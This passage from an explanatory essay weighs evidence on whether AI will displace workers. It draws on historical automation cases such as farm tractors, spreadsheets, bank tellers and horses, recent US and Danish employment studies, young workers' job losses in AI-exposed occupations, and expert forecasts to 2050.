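His evidence that people will keep buying human work comes partly from past spending. As countries grew richer, people spent more on services, and one study he cites attributes over three-quarters of the shift in spending between sectors to higher incomes rather than changing prices. But for most of that time, only people could provide most services. Someone who paid a nurse or a teacher may have wanted a person or only the care or lessons, and spending data can't distinguish the two.

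Experiments by the economist Alex Imas, which Albrecht also cites, come closer to testing the preference itself. Learning that other people could not buy the same artwork raised its value by 44 percent if a person had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. This suggests that people value scarcity more in human work, at least in art. The experiments don't show how much of their income people would spend on such things, or whether the same preference extends to work like accounting.

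Customers for human services would also need money. In the comments under his post, Byrnes argues that if people's only income came from serving one another, their combined wealth would run out as they bought goods and services from AI. They could keep paying each other only if some of them had another source of income, such as capital or government payments.

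## What do past automation and recent employment data show?

People who call the fear of AI job loss a lump of labor fallacy often appeal to history. Machines have been taking over human tasks for more than two centuries, and most people who want a job still have one. But the best-known examples differ in how much work they left for people and how long people had to adjust.

### Farms, spreadsheets and cash machines

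Farming's share of American employment fell from a third to 2 percent over about a century, or around 0.3 percentage points a year, on a16z's figures. At that pace, much of the change can happen as farmers retire and their children take other jobs. Tractors replaced people at ploughing and hauling, but people still drove and repaired the tractors, tended animals and ran the business. Those who left farming could move to factories, shops and offices, which had many tasks that no machine could do.

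VisiCalc, the first widely used electronic spreadsheet, went on sale in 1979. George writes that spreadsheets led to an "explosion of bookkeepers", but his figures show a loss of about 1 million bookkeepers and a gain of about 1.5 million financial analysts. In 2015, NPR's *Planet Money* reported that there were 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, and 600,000 more accountants. Software took over the arithmetic, while people still chose what to calculate and explained the results to clients and managers. Neither set of figures shows that the bookkeepers and clerks moved into the new jobs.

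Cash machines at first did little to reduce the number of bank teller jobs. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen reported that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas, which made up for most of the loss. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling accounts and solving problems.

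The number of tellers later fell, from about 600,000 in 2008 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had moved to banking online and on their phones, and banks closed branches. Cheaper branches had protected teller jobs only while customers still wanted to visit branches. The first American cash machine opened in 1969, so someone who judged the effect of bank automation after 30 years would have missed the decline.

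Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* adds the case of radiologists. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet the United States is short of radiologists, partly because its population is aging. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent each case is and sign the report.

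These cases support the claim that partial automation has not caused lasting mass unemployment. They don't show what would happen under full automation, because people kept some of the old tasks or moved to others that machines could not do. In 1965 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Machines still could not do so in 1985, so employment that year isn't evidence of what would have happened if they could.

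### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief said he expected people to become less important in production, as horses had in farming once tractors arrived. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, reports that the population of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread. Those sixty years of growing demand did not protect horses once engines could do nearly all their work, and by 1960 the population had fallen to 3 million.

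The usual reply is that people are far more versatile than horses, which couldn't retrain for office work when machines took over ploughing. People can also own machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce, and they may prefer to buy some services from each other. But versatility helps only while there are tasks that machines can't do as well and as cheaply. Ownership and votes could protect people's incomes, but they wouldn't give employers a reason to hire them.

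### The speed of change

Critics of the historical argument also worry that AI will give people less time to adjust. Around 1900, according to a16z, only 5 percent of American factories used electricity to power their machines, and it took until 1930 for electricity to supply almost 80 percent of manufacturing power. Chicago Booth Review reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet.

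Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. If AI removed as large a share of jobs in ten years as farming lost in a century, the annual loss would be about 3 percentage points instead of 0.3. New work might eventually appear, but many more people would have to retrain or move mid-career. Even a correct refutation of the lump of labor fallacy does not rule out this frictional kind of technological unemployment. But fast adoption is only indirect evidence of fast job loss, because a firm can buy a chatbot for all its staff without replacing any of them.

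### Employment since ChatGPT

In November 2026, four years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, US unemployment was 4.0 percent. The rate fell that month because people left the workforce, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 during the month and by 1 million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One analyst still called the figures "awesomely strong", reasoning that few idle people were left to hire. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it would miss anyone who gave up looking after losing a job to AI.

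Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale measured how the share of workers in each occupation changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the jobs at greatest risk should have shrunk. Instead, the researchers report in an article for Brookings that the shares stayed broadly stable. Their data end in the summer of 2025, but more recent payroll data also show no widespread job loss.

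Those data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists. They use records from the payroll company ADP for the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI systems like ChatGPT could do or help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

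### Young workers

The Stanford economists found that for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 employed in the two most exposed groups of jobs in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, there were about 110. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. This shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

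The often-quoted figure of 16 percent comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), an earlier version with data to September 2025. The economists adjusted it for changes in hiring at each firm, so that a bad year at a company would not look like an effect of AI. They now lead with the simpler comparison, and they say the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

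The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than others. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to do a task for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this use from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic classifies these conversations by whether the AI is doing a task or helping someone with it.

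AI may not be the main cause, so the economists tested several other explanations for the gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed, which is about 18 percentage points for young workers. Allowing for higher interest rates barely changes the gap, and allowing for remote work reduces it to about 15 points. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference.

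Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap, to about 9 points. That could mean something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't separate these possibilities.

Young workers in exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic. Their relative position rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, so a return to normal explains less than half of the fall. A more serious concern is that the ADP firms may not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The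 2-point gap could be due to chance. These problems make the size of the Stanford result less convincing than its direction.

Evidence from Denmark makes AI look less responsible for the decline in early-career employment. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the tools arrived. By December 2024, any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2 percent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline.

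Of the Danish chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, as one would expect if the amount of work in a job isn't fixed. But the data end two years after ChatGPT's launch, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Comparing firms with and without chatbots can also miss an effect common to both, such as employers everywhere putting off hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon.

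American studies of new graduates also report different results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for graduates whose majors were most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The two results may be compatible, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers recent graduates as a whole, so higher unemployment in a few majors could be hard to see. Unemployment figures also don't capture moves into lower-paying work, such as a programmer taking a job in a shop.

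### How each side reads the numbers

George accepts that entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI have become harder to find, but says that researchers have also found more entry-level jobs where AI assists people, and that the effect on total employment is close to zero. a16z adds that AI may have created jobs overall so far, because building data centers takes a lot of skilled workers. Those jobs depend on how long the building boom lasts.

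The newer Stanford results support George's point about assisted jobs more strongly for older workers than for young ones. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment grew quickly in the occupations where AI most often helps workers rather than replacing them. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for both automation and overall AI use, they found a clear benefit from assistance only for workers over 40, not for young workers. George also wrote that entry-level workers who had been hurt appeared to be recovering, citing lower unemployment among young software engineers. In the Stanford data, however, the gap continued to widen through June 2026.

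Critics see the job losses among young workers as an early warning. Total employment could easily hide these losses, since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and the jobs they lost in exposed occupations come to at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. If AI is replacing the tasks that beginners learn on, experienced workers may be safe for now while fewer people get the chance to become experienced. The payroll data are consistent with this, but they don't show that AI will later displace experienced workers.

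Even people at the same AI company disagree about AI's effect on jobs. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labor market. McCrory was describing the present, while the forecast by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still has several years to run.

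Stable employment also has two different explanations. Suppose there are 100 jobs. In one economy, AI takes over ten of them and new demand creates ten others. In another, AI speeds up many tasks but can't take over a whole job, and employers keep everyone on. Both economies still have 100 jobs, but only the first tests Andreessen's argument. George takes the totals as a sign that demand adjusts. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, pairs the same lack of job losses with the claim that generative AI cannot replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

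To tell the two economies apart, researchers would need to follow people whose whole jobs AI had taken over and see whether they found other work at similar pay. There seem to be too few such people so far to settle the question. The Danish and Stanford studies both found little sign that workers in exposed jobs were losing their jobs faster than other workers, although the Stanford economists cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

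### Forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The typical respondent in each group predicted large advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in the share of adults who have or want a job, about what an aging population would cause anyway.

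The researchers also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In that scenario, the experts expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of the drop to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs. That would be a large change, but the share would still be almost nine-tenths of today's. The forecasts don't show whether the experts expect new demand to keep people employed or businesses to adopt AI slowly. The researchers had reminded them that regulation and social norms could delay its use.

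A model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, with McCrory among its authors, gives a much wider range of outcomes. If AI brings modest change, unemployment is only a tenth of a percentage point higher by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, compared with the roughly 4 percent that Karger's experts expected under rapid progress. The model estimates the effects of assumed advances in AI and doesn't predict whether those advances will happen.

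Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how quickly AI would improve. Two economists could therefore agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 but expect very different numbers of people to be working in 2050.
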